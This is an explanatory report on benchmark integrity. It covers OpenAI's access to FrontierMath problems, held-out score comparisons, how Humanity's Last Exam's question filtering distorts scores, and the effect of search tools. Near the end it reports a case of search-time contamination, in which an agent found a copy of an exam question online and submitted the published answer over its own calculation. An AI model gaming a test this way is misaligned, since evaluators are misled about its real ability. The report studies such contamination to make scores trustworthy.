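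Epoch AI's first statements about the held-out set, the problems it keeps from OpenAI, were also misleading. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had not seen the set and that it allowed independent verification, but Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing it. In its clarification, Epoch AI then said that it was finalizing a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would own these too and receive their statements but not their solutions. When OpenAI announced o3, there was no finished held-out set to test it on.

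Epoch AI had concealed a conflict of interest, but nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, so the economist Paul Romer overstated the case in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* when he called the affair the collapse of FrontierMath. Glazer personally believed that the o3 score was legitimate, although Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. The dates partly support his claim, since work on writing the problems began around September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December. This timing argument does not apply to later models, which OpenAI developed when it had had the problems for much longer.

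### How access could raise a score

The most direct way to misuse a test is to train a model on its solutions. The model can then memorize the final answers, or the decisive step of each argument, which raises its score on those problems but does little for others. Epoch AI could look for this by comparing the model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks. A model that memorized answers should score higher on the first group.

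Training on the statements alone takes more effort, because reasoning training needs an answer to check each attempt against. A developer could pay mathematicians to solve the problem, or let a strong model attempt it many times and treat the most common answer as correct. The second method works best on problems the model already solves some of the time, and it can reinforce a mistake the model usually makes. Because OpenAI has the statements of all the problems in Tiers 1–3, this kind of training could raise its scores on both sides of the comparison there, leaving the gap small.

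A developer can also benefit from a test without training on any of it. It can run the test on many experimental models, keep the training methods that produce the best scores, and buy or write similar practice problems. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion considered this the main danger. They argued that Epoch AI's tests of finished models give a developer only an occasional score, whereas a developer with its own copy of the test can measure every small experiment. One participant thought that good tests of this difficulty were scarcer and more useful to developers than training data.

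Gains from this last practice may be partly real. If the chosen method makes a model better at algebraic geometry in general, the higher score reflects a real improvement. The score is misleading only to the extent that the model has learned patterns peculiar to FrontierMath, such as how its authors turn a theorem into a question with a numerical answer. Researchers could test for this with new problems from other authors, but not with problems held back from the same collection, because those share the same patterns.

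The agreement that Epoch AI reported in January 2025 covers only part of this. Besiroglu described it as a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the materials in model training. Taken in its ordinary sense, this rules out training on problem statements or solutions, but not comparing training methods by their FrontierMath scores. McAleese more broadly denied any guidance from the data, but only for o1 and o3.

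### What reaches the developer during a test

Even a problem that Epoch AI never hands over doesn't stay entirely secret once a model has attempted it. Testers usually reach commercial models through an API, the channel through which other software sends requests to the developer's servers. On Epoch AI's standard scaffold, a test proceeds as follows:

1. Epoch AI's software sends the problem statement and the instructions. Encryption can protect them on the way, but the developer's servers must have the readable text in order to run the model on it.
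2. The model writes its reasoning on those servers. The developer can store all of it, including any reasoning that it hides from customers.
3. If the model calls the Python tool, its code goes to Epoch AI's software, which runs the code and returns the printed output. The developer's servers handle both.
4. The model submits its answer. Epoch AI's software compares it with the stored solution and doesn't send back the result.

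The developer could therefore have the problem statement and a complete record of the attempt, but not the correct answer or the grade. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and two competing systems in web applications with search, where the developer can also record the search queries and an outside search provider may see them. A query can reveal much of a problem, or the theorem that solves it.

A developer could easily collect every problem by searching its stored requests for the opening words of Epoch AI's prompt, which is public. The answers are harder to get. If a model reaches the same large integer by different routes in several attempts, that number is probably right, but its attempts don't produce a reliable answer to problems it cannot solve.

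Published commentary can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, on the tests of GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, names the mathematicians who wrote several of the solved problems and gives their fields. One is Joel Hass, who works in low-dimensional topology. OpenAI could probably use this information and the stored attempts to identify Hass's problem and conclude that the submitted answer was correct. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but each test makes a held-out problem less secret, even when everyone follows the rules.

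In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had earlier dismissed the danger put the odds at 2 to 1 or better against a company searching its records for test problems. He cited bad publicity, internal privacy rules and the risk that an employee would object or inform the public. He added that he had become less confident because OpenAI seemed to be in internal disorder.

### Protections and their limits

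A contract can forbid training on the problems at little cost. After Besiroglu mentioned the verbal agreement, one participant demanded a written one and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A FrontierMath contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure him much either, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it and developers often train on test data without noticing. Someone responded that breaching a written contract carries a greater legal risk if a whistleblower reveals it. A written contract would therefore discourage deliberate misuse but wouldn't prevent accidental training on the problems.

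Under zero data retention, a developer doesn't store a customer's requests or the model's responses, except where the law requires it. This would prevent the developer from later searching the text or accidentally training on it. But the text still passes through the developer's servers, and the customer has to trust the developer to delete it. Zero data retention for an API also doesn't automatically extend to a web application. Epoch AI's description of its FrontierMath method doesn't mention zero data retention.

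If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a tester can run the model without using the developer's servers. Epoch AI did this with DeepSeek-V3.2. For data security, it used Fireworks, a company that hosts published models, instead of DeepSeek's own API. It first checked on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well on both. Many requests to Fireworks failed, which limited the run to 100 problems. Fireworks also received the problem statements, so Epoch AI still had to trust an outside company, though a hosting company has less to gain from the problems than a developer does. A tester can avoid this only by running the weights on its own machines. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so testers can't use either option for those models.

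For a closed system, the tester can at least keep the developer's staff away from the test. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of a Google system in which several Gemini-based agents divide up a mathematical project. Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers itself. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's working files during the evaluation, so they could not help the system or adjust it halfway through. But the system ran on Google's infrastructure, so whether the problems stay private after the test depends on what Google stores and who may read it.

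OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a browser and other tools, reversed these roles. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* lists 16 runs that OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded. Epoch AI could check the answers, and OpenAI needed no answer key. But Epoch AI could not observe how OpenAI ran the system or whether it had made further runs that it didn't submit.

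Epoch AI's remaining protection is to withhold some problems and solutions from OpenAI. By March 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to all but 53. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and neither for the other 20. Those 20 statements have still been on OpenAI's servers, because Epoch AI tested OpenAI's models on them. It ran GPT-5 Pro through both the web application and the API, and used the ChatGPT website for GPT-5.2 Pro when the API kept timing out.

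### The held-out comparisons

Epoch AI has published results for both groups of problems for three OpenAI models, all on v1. The p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test on the counts. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this unusual if OpenAI's access had no effect and the two groups were equally hard. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Epoch AI gives only percentages for Tiers 1–3, so the counts for those tiers are the whole numbers that best fit the percentages.

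| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, solutions withheld | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Oct 2025, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Jan 2026 | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 2026 | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 2026 | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | about 0.2 |

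For GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4, the test works like a card game. Take 48 cards, one for each problem, and mark 28 of them as known to OpenAI. Shuffle them and deal 18, the number that the model solved. If access is irrelevant, the solved problems should be a random deal of this kind, with 10.5 known problems on average. The chance of exactly k known problems among the 18 is

P(k) = C(28, k) × C(20, 18 − k) / C(48, 18),

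where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The model solved seven known problems. P(7) is 0.027, and the chance of seven or fewer is 0.035. A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are at least as improbable, which here means 14 or more known problems, with a chance of 0.033. Together these give 0.068, just above the conventional limit.

A common approximation based on the normal distribution gives about 0.03 for the same numbers. It is less reliable with such small counts, but the disagreement shows that calling this result insignificant matters little. The direction of the difference is more informative, because models that had memorized solutions should do better on the 28 known problems. All three of OpenAI's models did worse on them, and for GPT-5.2 Pro the difference is significant even by Fisher's test. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's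 result that there was no evidence of overfitting, meaning here a score raised by familiarity with particular problems.

Seeing a solution doesn't normally make a problem harder, so the 20 withheld problems are probably easier than the other 28. The three results are also not independent, because the models solved many of the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, solved 11 of the 13 problems that at least one earlier model had solved.

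If the withheld problems are easier, GPT-5.4 Pro could do better on them even if OpenAI's access to the other problems raised its score on those. Suppose that models from other developers solved 10% of the 28 accessible problems and 55% of the 20 withheld ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the 28 would then look suspiciously high. If the other models also solved about 25% and 55%, the gap would reflect difficulty alone. Epoch AI has the data to make this comparison because it has tested Google's, Anthropic's and xAI's models on the same problems, but its posts on the three OpenAI models give the split only for those models.

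In Tiers 1–3, the difference is in the direction that memorization would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems with known solutions. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.519 × 0.481 / 237 + 0.415 × 0.585 / 53) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 points in favor of the withheld problems to 25 points in favor of the known ones. The data are consistent with no advantage at all and also with a large one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 53 withheld problems, since the 237 others pin down their own average fairly well.

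A test like this has an 80% chance of producing a significant result only if the true advantage is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or about 21 points for Tiers 1–3 and 40 points for Tier 4. With 18 problems solved in Tier 4, the result would have been significant evidence of memorization only if at least 14 of them had come from the 28 known problems and at most four from the 20 others. Even if Epoch AI had withheld more solutions, splitting the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 evenly, the true advantage would still have had to be about 16 points for the same 80% chance.

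The mistakes in v1 allow a more precise check for memorization. A model that had memorized OpenAI's copy of a faulty solution would give the same wrong answer, which a model working from the problem statement would rarely reach unless it made the author's mistake. Epoch AI has the old answer keys and the models' submissions, so it could count how often OpenAI's models matched a wrong key and compare that with the rate for models whose developers never had the solutions. Even a few unexplained matches on answers that are large numbers would be stronger evidence than a ten-point gap in scores.

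### High scores without the solutions

When FrontierMath launched, every model scored under 2%. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI didn't have (95% confidence interval about 28% to 55%). If those problems are typical, having the other solutions raised the model's overall score of 50% by at most eight or nine points. The rest of the rise needs another explanation, and training on the problem statements could be part of it.

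Epoch AI has not published a new held-out comparison since the June 2026 correction. It states on its v2 page that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, but does not give the number. The best Tier 4 scores are now so high that a held-out comparison could show almost no difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. An online model tracker that relays data from Epoch AI lists a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100%.

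Astra's result is still useful. The revision removed seven private Tier 4 problems. Even if all seven were among the 20 withheld ones, 13 withheld problems would remain, and Astra missed at most one. If Epoch AI has not given OpenAI any more solutions since March, Astra solved at least 12 of 13, or 92%, without OpenAI having the answers. It could still have benefited from problem statements that reached OpenAI in earlier tests, or from practice on similar problems.

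Other developers' results are evidence against access being the main cause of the rise. Only OpenAI has this access, yet its models have often scored lower than its competitors'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the Tier 4 record of 19% until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%. In spring 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system had no token limit and probably cost more to run than the earlier models, so this was not a fair comparison between models. But the result shows that a developer without the solutions could reach the highest score at the time. Later, on the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 13 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same scaffold.

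### The private questions of Humanity's Last Exam

The danger is greater for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), because anyone can download its 2,500 questions and answers. A developer may train on them by accident if the text it collects from the web includes a copy. Scale Labs says the private set is meant for periodic checks on this, but the organizers have published no results from it, so outsiders cannot tell whether models do worse on questions they could not have seen.

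HLE is better suited to such a test than FrontierMath. Suppose the organizers ran a model on 500 private questions and it answered about half of them correctly, as it did on the 2,500 public ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 2.4 points, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point advantage. The organizers would need private questions of the same difficulty and subject mix, or results from older models to correct for the differences.

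The supply of private questions is also limited. Testing a model through the developer's API sends private HLE questions to the developer's servers, just as it does FrontierMath problems. HLE-Rolling, the September 2026 revision, includes some of the harder private questions, so these can no longer serve as an unseen comparison for models trained after its release.

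## Humanity's Last Exam without tools, from 3% to 25%

The gap between GPT-4o's 2.7% and GPT-5's 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) may overstate the difference in the two models' abilities. The organizers kept only questions that several 2024 models had failed, which lowered those models' scores. Any model built after January 2025 could have trained on the public questions, which would raise its score.

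### How the organizers filtered the questions

The organizers' software tested each submitted question on several leading models before any reviewer saw it. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, text-only questions went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Questions with an image went to all of these except o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images. An exact-answer question passed if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

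Scale Labs states the multiple-choice rule differently, saying that accuracy across all the models can't exceed random chance. With five options and six models, the two versions agree, because one correct answer in six (17%) is below chance (20%) and two (33%) are above it. They conflict for image questions, because one correct answer from four models (25%) is already above chance.

The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues described a set of 3,000 questions, and the final public set has 2,500. Second-round reviewers were told to mark down questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program. The models used to filter questions had neither, so such questions would have passed without testing much knowledge or reasoning.

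The 70,000 attempts probably include several versions of some questions. When a model got the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the question's writer to change it, for example by adding answer options. The models could then fail on the new version, which made the selection stricter than a single round of testing would have.

### What the filter does to a score

Suppose a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt. If the question passes the filter only when the model fails all m independent attempts, it passes with probability (1 − p)^m. With six attempts, a question that the model never solves always passes, one with p = 0.2 passes 26% of the time, and one with p = 0.5 passes less than 2% of the time.

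Now take 1,000 submitted questions, 500 with p = 0 and 500 with p = 0.2. Before filtering, the model can expect to solve 100 of them, which is a score of 10%. After six attempts, all 500 impossible questions remain, but only about 131 of the others (500 × 0.8⁶). If the model tries the remaining 631 questions afresh, it solves about 26 of them, or 4.2%. Its ability hasn't changed. With only four attempts, as for image questions, the score would be 5.8%. In general, the expected score after filtering is

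E[p(1 − p)^m] / E[(1 − p)^m],

where E is the average over all submitted questions.

The drop occurs because some questions are easier than others. If every question had p = 0.1, the filter would remove nearly half of them and leave the expected score at 10%. Later results suggest that difficulty varies widely even among the published questions. Stanford's AIMS Lab collected answers from 19 later systems to 1,792 questions and found solve rates from 0% to 100%. The data cover only 39% of the possible system-question pairs, so some rates are based on very few answers.

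The calculation also treats six different models as six independent attempts by one model. But models learn from much of the same text and tend to fail on the same questions. If all six always succeeded or failed together, they would filter no better than a single attempt. In that case, 400 of the 500 easier questions would remain, and a fresh run would score 80 out of 900, or 8.9%. The more alike the models are, the less the filter lowers the score on a fresh run.

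But a model used in the filter may repeat the answers it gave then. If it repeats them all exactly, it scores zero on every exact-answer question, whatever its ability. Phan and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 where they could, which makes a model nearly always pick the most probable next token, so its answers change little between runs. The o1 models allowed only temperature 1, at which answers vary more. If the filter used the same versions and settings, GPT-4o would have mostly repeated its wrong answers, while o1 had another chance to answer correctly. This could explain some of the gap between their scores.

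The multiple-choice questions, 24% of the set, illustrate how low the resulting floor can be. Suppose six models guess at random among five options, and a question passes the filter if at most one of them is right. The chance of passing is 0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66. Any given model guessed right on 10% of the questions that pass. If it repeats its guesses on the test, it gets 10% of the multiple-choice questions right, or 2.4% of the whole test. A model not used in the filter would get 20% of them right by guessing, or 4.8% of the test. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is close to the 2.4% expected from a guessing model used in the filter.

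For these reasons the organizers say that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 1.4 points, or 35 questions, which is more than chance would explain by the usual statistics. But the error margins only account for which questions happened to be in the set, not for how closely each model repeated the answers it had given during filtering.

### The scores and their settings

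The scores in the table below come from the published paper, except those for Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, which come from the preprint by Phan and colleagues. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Used in the filter | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Full set | 2.7% ± 0.6 | 89 |
| Grok 2 | No | Full set | 3.0% | 87 |
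| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Full set | 4.1% ± 0.8 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Full set | 4.6% ± 0.8 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | Full set | 6.6% | 82 |
| o1 | Yes | Full set | 8.0% ± 1.1 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | Text-only subset | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 73 |
| o3-mini, high effort | No | Text-only subset | 13.4% | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No, newer than the public questions | Full set | 7.8% ± 1.1 | 75 |
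| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, newer than the public questions | Full set | 21.6% ± 1.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | No, newer than the public questions | Full set | 25.3% ± 1.7 | 50 |

Each model answered without tools, using a standard prompt that required an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. Using the text-only subset makes little difference to the comparison, since o1 scored 7.8% on it and 8.0% on the full set. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ran at temperature 0.7, while o3-mini and o1 ran at 1. According to an online encyclopedia entry on HLE, the Gemini 2.5 Pro score is for a June 2025 preview version. The published table doesn't give GPT-5's reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model works on a question.

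### How much of the rise the filter explains

Models that were not used in the filter give a rough check on its effect. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports that o1-mini scored 4.1% on the early version of the test and Llama 3.2 90B scored 5.5%, a gap of more than twice its standard error. Llama, a Meta model without reasoning training, is unlikely to be better at expert questions than o1-mini. The filter explains the gap well, because it used o1-mini but not Llama, and Llama's score is close to the 4.8% expected from guessing.

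Grok 2 was not used in the filter and still scored 3.0%, so the filter was not the only reason for the low scores. The questions were hard for 2024 models in general, or at least Grok 2 shared the weaknesses of the six models that had failed them. For example, it may have chosen the same plausible wrong options.

Comparing only models that were not used to select the questions avoids most of the problem. On the text-only subset, Grok 2 scored 3.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%, DeepSeek R1 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. The organizers count all four models as older than the benchmark's public release. Scores had thus already quadrupled without either distortion, and the three higher-scoring models are all reasoning models.

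The subjects in which o3-mini did better than o1 also suggest that reasoning explains the gain. On text-only questions, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics against o1's 7.4%, and 15.3% in physics against 6.9%. The two were equal in computer science at 8.4%, and o3-mini scored lower in the humanities, 5.2% against 8.8%. When each subject is weighted by its share of the full test, mathematics and physics account for nearly all of the overall gain. If o3-mini's only advantage had been that it wasn't used to filter the questions, it would probably have scored higher in every subject. The evidence isn't conclusive, because o3-mini is a smaller model and probably knows less, which could have canceled out that advantage in subjects that depend on knowledge.

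These results allow a rough estimate of how much the filter exaggerated the rise. Suppose GPT-4o would have matched Llama's 5.5% if the organizers had left it out of the filter. The filter would then account for about 3 of the 22.6 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Suppose, more generously, that o1 would have matched o3-mini's 13.4%. The filter would then account for about 5 of the 17.3 points between o1 and GPT-5, leaving about 12 to other causes. Both assumptions are guesses, but the filter could explain the whole rise from o1 to GPT-5 only if o1 would have answered about a quarter of the questions correctly without it.

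The filter's second effect is on every later score. HLE contains only the small share of submissions that older models couldn't answer, so it magnifies differences between models. If GPT-5 solved a quarter of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, that would be less than 5% of the 70,000 attempts. In most of the other attempts, at least one older model had already answered correctly. A rise from 3% to 25% on HLE may therefore correspond to a much smaller improvement on the questions experts would ordinarily ask. The filter also favored questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answered one of these correctly would be marked wrong.

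### What public questions may add

A January 2026 article from the University of Sydney compares AI developers' use of benchmarks to "cramming for the exam" and argues that a model trained this way only gets better at the particular test. The article mentions the jump in scores since HLE went online, but the jump alone doesn't show what caused it.

Access to the questions alone evidently doesn't produce a high score. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, about the same as o1, although Anthropic could have downloaded the questions. The encyclopedia entry on HLE lists other 2025 models that also scored below 10%, including Z.ai's GLM 4.5 at 8.3%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 5.7% and Mistral Medium 3 at 4.5%. If copies of the questions in ordinary web text raised scores substantially, these models would probably show some of that effect too. Their scores are not evidence about what happens when a developer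 deliberately trains on the questions.

systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18.8% at its launch in March 2025, two months after the questions became public. This matches the best entry, 18.81%, in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a table from 10 April. Google would have finished most of the model's pre-training before the questions appeared, so accidental copies of them in its web text are unlikely to explain the score. Two months would have been enough to add the questions late in training, but nobody has shown that Google did.

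Phan and colleagues, who organized the exam, thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The leading score without tools in January 2026 was 38.3%, so scores rose steeply but more slowly than that.

### Longer answers and higher accuracy

Reasoning models wrote far more text per question than ordinary models, which could explain part of their lead. The HLE Contributors Consortium plotted accuracy by length for responses from six reasoning models: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet.

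Up to about 2¹⁴ tokens, or 16,384, accuracy followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of length:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens).

Doubling from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens yields the same gain of b points as doubling from 1,024 to 2,048, but takes eight times as many additional tokens. Because accuracy fell beyond 16,384 tokens, the consortium concluded that a larger reasoning budget is not always best.

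The data don't establish that conclusion, because each model determined the length of its own responses, whereas a budget is a limit set by the tester. If a model wrote more on harder questions, accuracy can fall with length even if longer reasoning always helps. Suppose a model solves 30% of moderately hard questions with 8,000 tokens and 40% with 32,000, while for very hard questions it solves 5% and 10%. If nine tenths of its 8,000-token responses are to moderately hard questions and the rest are to very hard ones, 27.5% are correct (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5%). If those proportions are reversed for its 32,000-token responses, 13% are correct (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%). Accuracy falls by more than half, although the extra tokens improved results on both kinds of question.

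The rising part of the curve is just as hard to interpret. If harder questions draw longer answers there too, the true benefit of each doubling is larger than the curve shows. But the filter could also make the curve overstate the benefit. It removed many questions on which a model's first answer was correct, so short answers may do worse on HLE than elsewhere. Measuring the effect of length itself would require giving one model the same questions under different length limits, or with its reasoning switched on and off.

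Long responses are not enough for a high score. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the six models whose long responses the consortium analyzed, scored 7.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%.

### Confidence in wrong answers

To compute the calibration error on HLE, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence and, in each group, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the root mean square of these gaps:

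error = √( Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)² ),

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90% confidence, of which 20 are right, and 20 answers with 50% confidence, of which 8 are right. The gaps are 65 and 10 points, and the error is √(0.8 × 65² + 0.2 × 10²), or about 58. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, calibration error fell from 89 to 50, partly as an automatic result of higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident and states about the same confidence for every answer, that confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That gives about 92% for GPT-4o and 75% for GPT-5. If GPT-5 had stated GPT-4o's confidence, its error would have been about 66. On this simplified calculation, 23 of the 39 points come from more correct answers and 16 from lower confidence.

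Gemini 2.5 Pro made no such progress. Its accuracy was eight times GPT-4o's, but by the same calculation, its confidence was about 94%, as high as before. Another entry on Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard had nearly the same accuracy, 20.3%, but a calibration error of 34, compared with Gemini's 72.

Even at higher scores, models with similar accuracy could have very different calibration errors. On a later version of the leaderboard, at Scale Labs, the second and third entries had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% but calibration errors of 20 and 51. A user who has to decide which answers to check would be much better off with the second entry.

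## Deep research and the effect of search and code

On 2 February 2025, two days after it released o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that spends several minutes searching the web and then writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports a score of 26.6%, with web browsing and Python, on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which was then less than two weeks old. In the same table, o3-mini at high effort scored 13.0% on the text-only subset, without tools. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* reported a 183% improvement, which matches a rise from DeepSeek R1's 9.4% and leaves out o3-mini. Six months later, GPT-5 scored 25.3% without tools, so a model could reach a similar score without search.

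### How a deep research agent works

An agent is a model that works in repeated steps, using tools and choosing each step in light of what the last one returned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write the record of such a run as

H = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τ_T, a_T)},

where q is the question, τ is a passage of reasoning, a is an action and o is what the action returns. The last action is the answer. Searching and reading are separate actions. A search returns a ranked list of links with short excerpts, and the agent must then decide which pages to open.

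On the HLE question about the small bone in a hummingbird's tail, a run might go like this:

1. The model works out that it needs an anatomical description of one tail muscle and the bone inside its tendon.
2. It searches for the name of the muscle together with the name of the bird group.
3. It opens the most promising paper and finds that it covers only swifts, which are relatives of hummingbirds.
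4. It revises the plan, follows a reference to an older study, and finds the number of tendons there.
5. It looks for a second source and answers.

Code helps with other questions. One HLE question gives five classes of graphs and asks in which of them a certain random walk always settles into a uniform distribution. An agent can write a program that builds small graphs of each class and computes the distribution the walk settles into. One counterexample rules out a class, so if four classes fail, the agent can choose the fifth without a proof.

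OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using the same methods as for o1. The model learned to plan a search and to backtrack when a line of inquiry failed. In ordinary use, it takes 5 to 30 minutes per request.

### Several changes behind one score

The rise from 13.0% to 26.6% doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because much else changed too. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes deep research's underlying model as an early version of o3, whereas o3-mini is a smaller model in the same family. OpenAI had also trained the deep research model specifically for browsing, gave it far more time, and tested it on questions that included images, which o3-mini could not read.

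More time can raise a score even when the model and the tools stay the same. OpenAI found that the model did better on an internal set of expert tasks when it could make more tool calls. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that often require browsing, deep research scored 67.4% with one attempt per question and 72.6% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

The release of o3 in April 2025 allows a rough breakdown of the gap on HLE. OpenAI reported 20.3% for o3 without tools and 24.9% with Python and browsing. The 13.6 points between o3-mini and deep research then divide as follows:

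- From o3-mini to o3, both without tools, the score rises by 7.3 points.
- Python and browsing add 4.6 points to o3.
- The version trained for deep research, with its longer runs, adds another 1.7 points.

By this estimate, the better model accounts for more than half of the gap and the tools for about a third. The last step is too small to interpret, given its standard error of about 1.2 points. The other steps are also approximate, because OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it and the organizers of HLE removed some easily searched questions in early April. If OpenAI tested o3 on the revised set, tools could add less to its score than they could in February.

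Compared with o1, deep research gained most in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. This pattern is consistent with a mix of causes. Search probably helped in chemistry and in the humanities and social sciences, while better reasoning and Python could each have produced the gain in mathematics.

### The same model with and without tools

The effect of tools is clearer when the same model is tested with and without them. The following table lists four such comparisons on HLE. The figures for o3 and Claude Mythos Preview come from the developers' own tests.

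| System | Questions | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Tools allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Very probably the full set | 20.3% | 24.9% | 4.6 | Browsing and Python | OpenAI |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Set not specified | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | Web search | Wang and colleagues |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, tested 2026 | 149 medical questions | 15.4% (search off) | 24.8% | 9.4 | Web search | Wang and colleagues |
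| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Full set | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | Search, page fetching and code | Notes on Anthropic's report |

Scores were about 5 to 13 points higher with tools. With tools, o3 missed about 6% fewer questions, and Mythos Preview missed about 18% fewer. Newer models may use tools better, but Mythos Preview could also write far more when it had them. Runs without tools are usually shorter, and none of these comparisons gave both runs the same token budget, so part of each gain may come from longer reasoning.

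The test of Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, measured the effect of search separately from the effect of training a model to use it. The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 19 of the 149 questions correctly. The trained agent answered 23 correctly without search and 37 with it, so the training added four correct answers and search added 14. The sample is small, and the gain from search is only about twice its standard error if the agent's two runs are treated as separate samples.

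In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, with and without web access. Web access roughly tripled the HLE score of Sonar Deep Research, the strongest searcher. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, each of the three scored about the same either way. The models apparently knew or could derive most of the GPQA answers, whereas HLE questions more often depend on an obscure fact.

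Tools still explain only a small part of the long rise on HLE. Between o1 and Mythos Preview, the best scores without tools in this record rose from 8.0% to 56.8%, or almost 49 points. Adding tools then raised the score by another eight points. Comparisons are misleading mainly when they set a score with tools beside an older one without them, as the first reports on deep research did.

### Facts, theorems and published answers

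Most of what an agent finds is legitimate help. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer of an HLE question could confirm the answer only because they knew a decades-old paper that the other reviewers didn't. An agent that finds the paper has done the same work as that reviewer. Search should help less with questions that contributors based on their own experiments, since those results may not be on the web.

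In mathematics, a search can turn up a theorem that replaces a long derivation. Suppose a problem asks how many ways nine roads can connect ten named towns so that every town is reachable from every other. Cayley's formula gives the answer for n towns as n^(n−2), so the model only has to compute 10⁸, or 100,000,000. It must still recognize that the roads form a tree, the type of graph the formula counts, and on a harder problem this recognition can take most of the effort.

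An agent can also find the test question and its answer while searching. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination, which they define as a search that returns clues to an answer from material derived from the test. A textbook or paper that contains the needed fact does not count. In one of their examples, Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, found a different answer in a copy of HLE, and submitted that instead.

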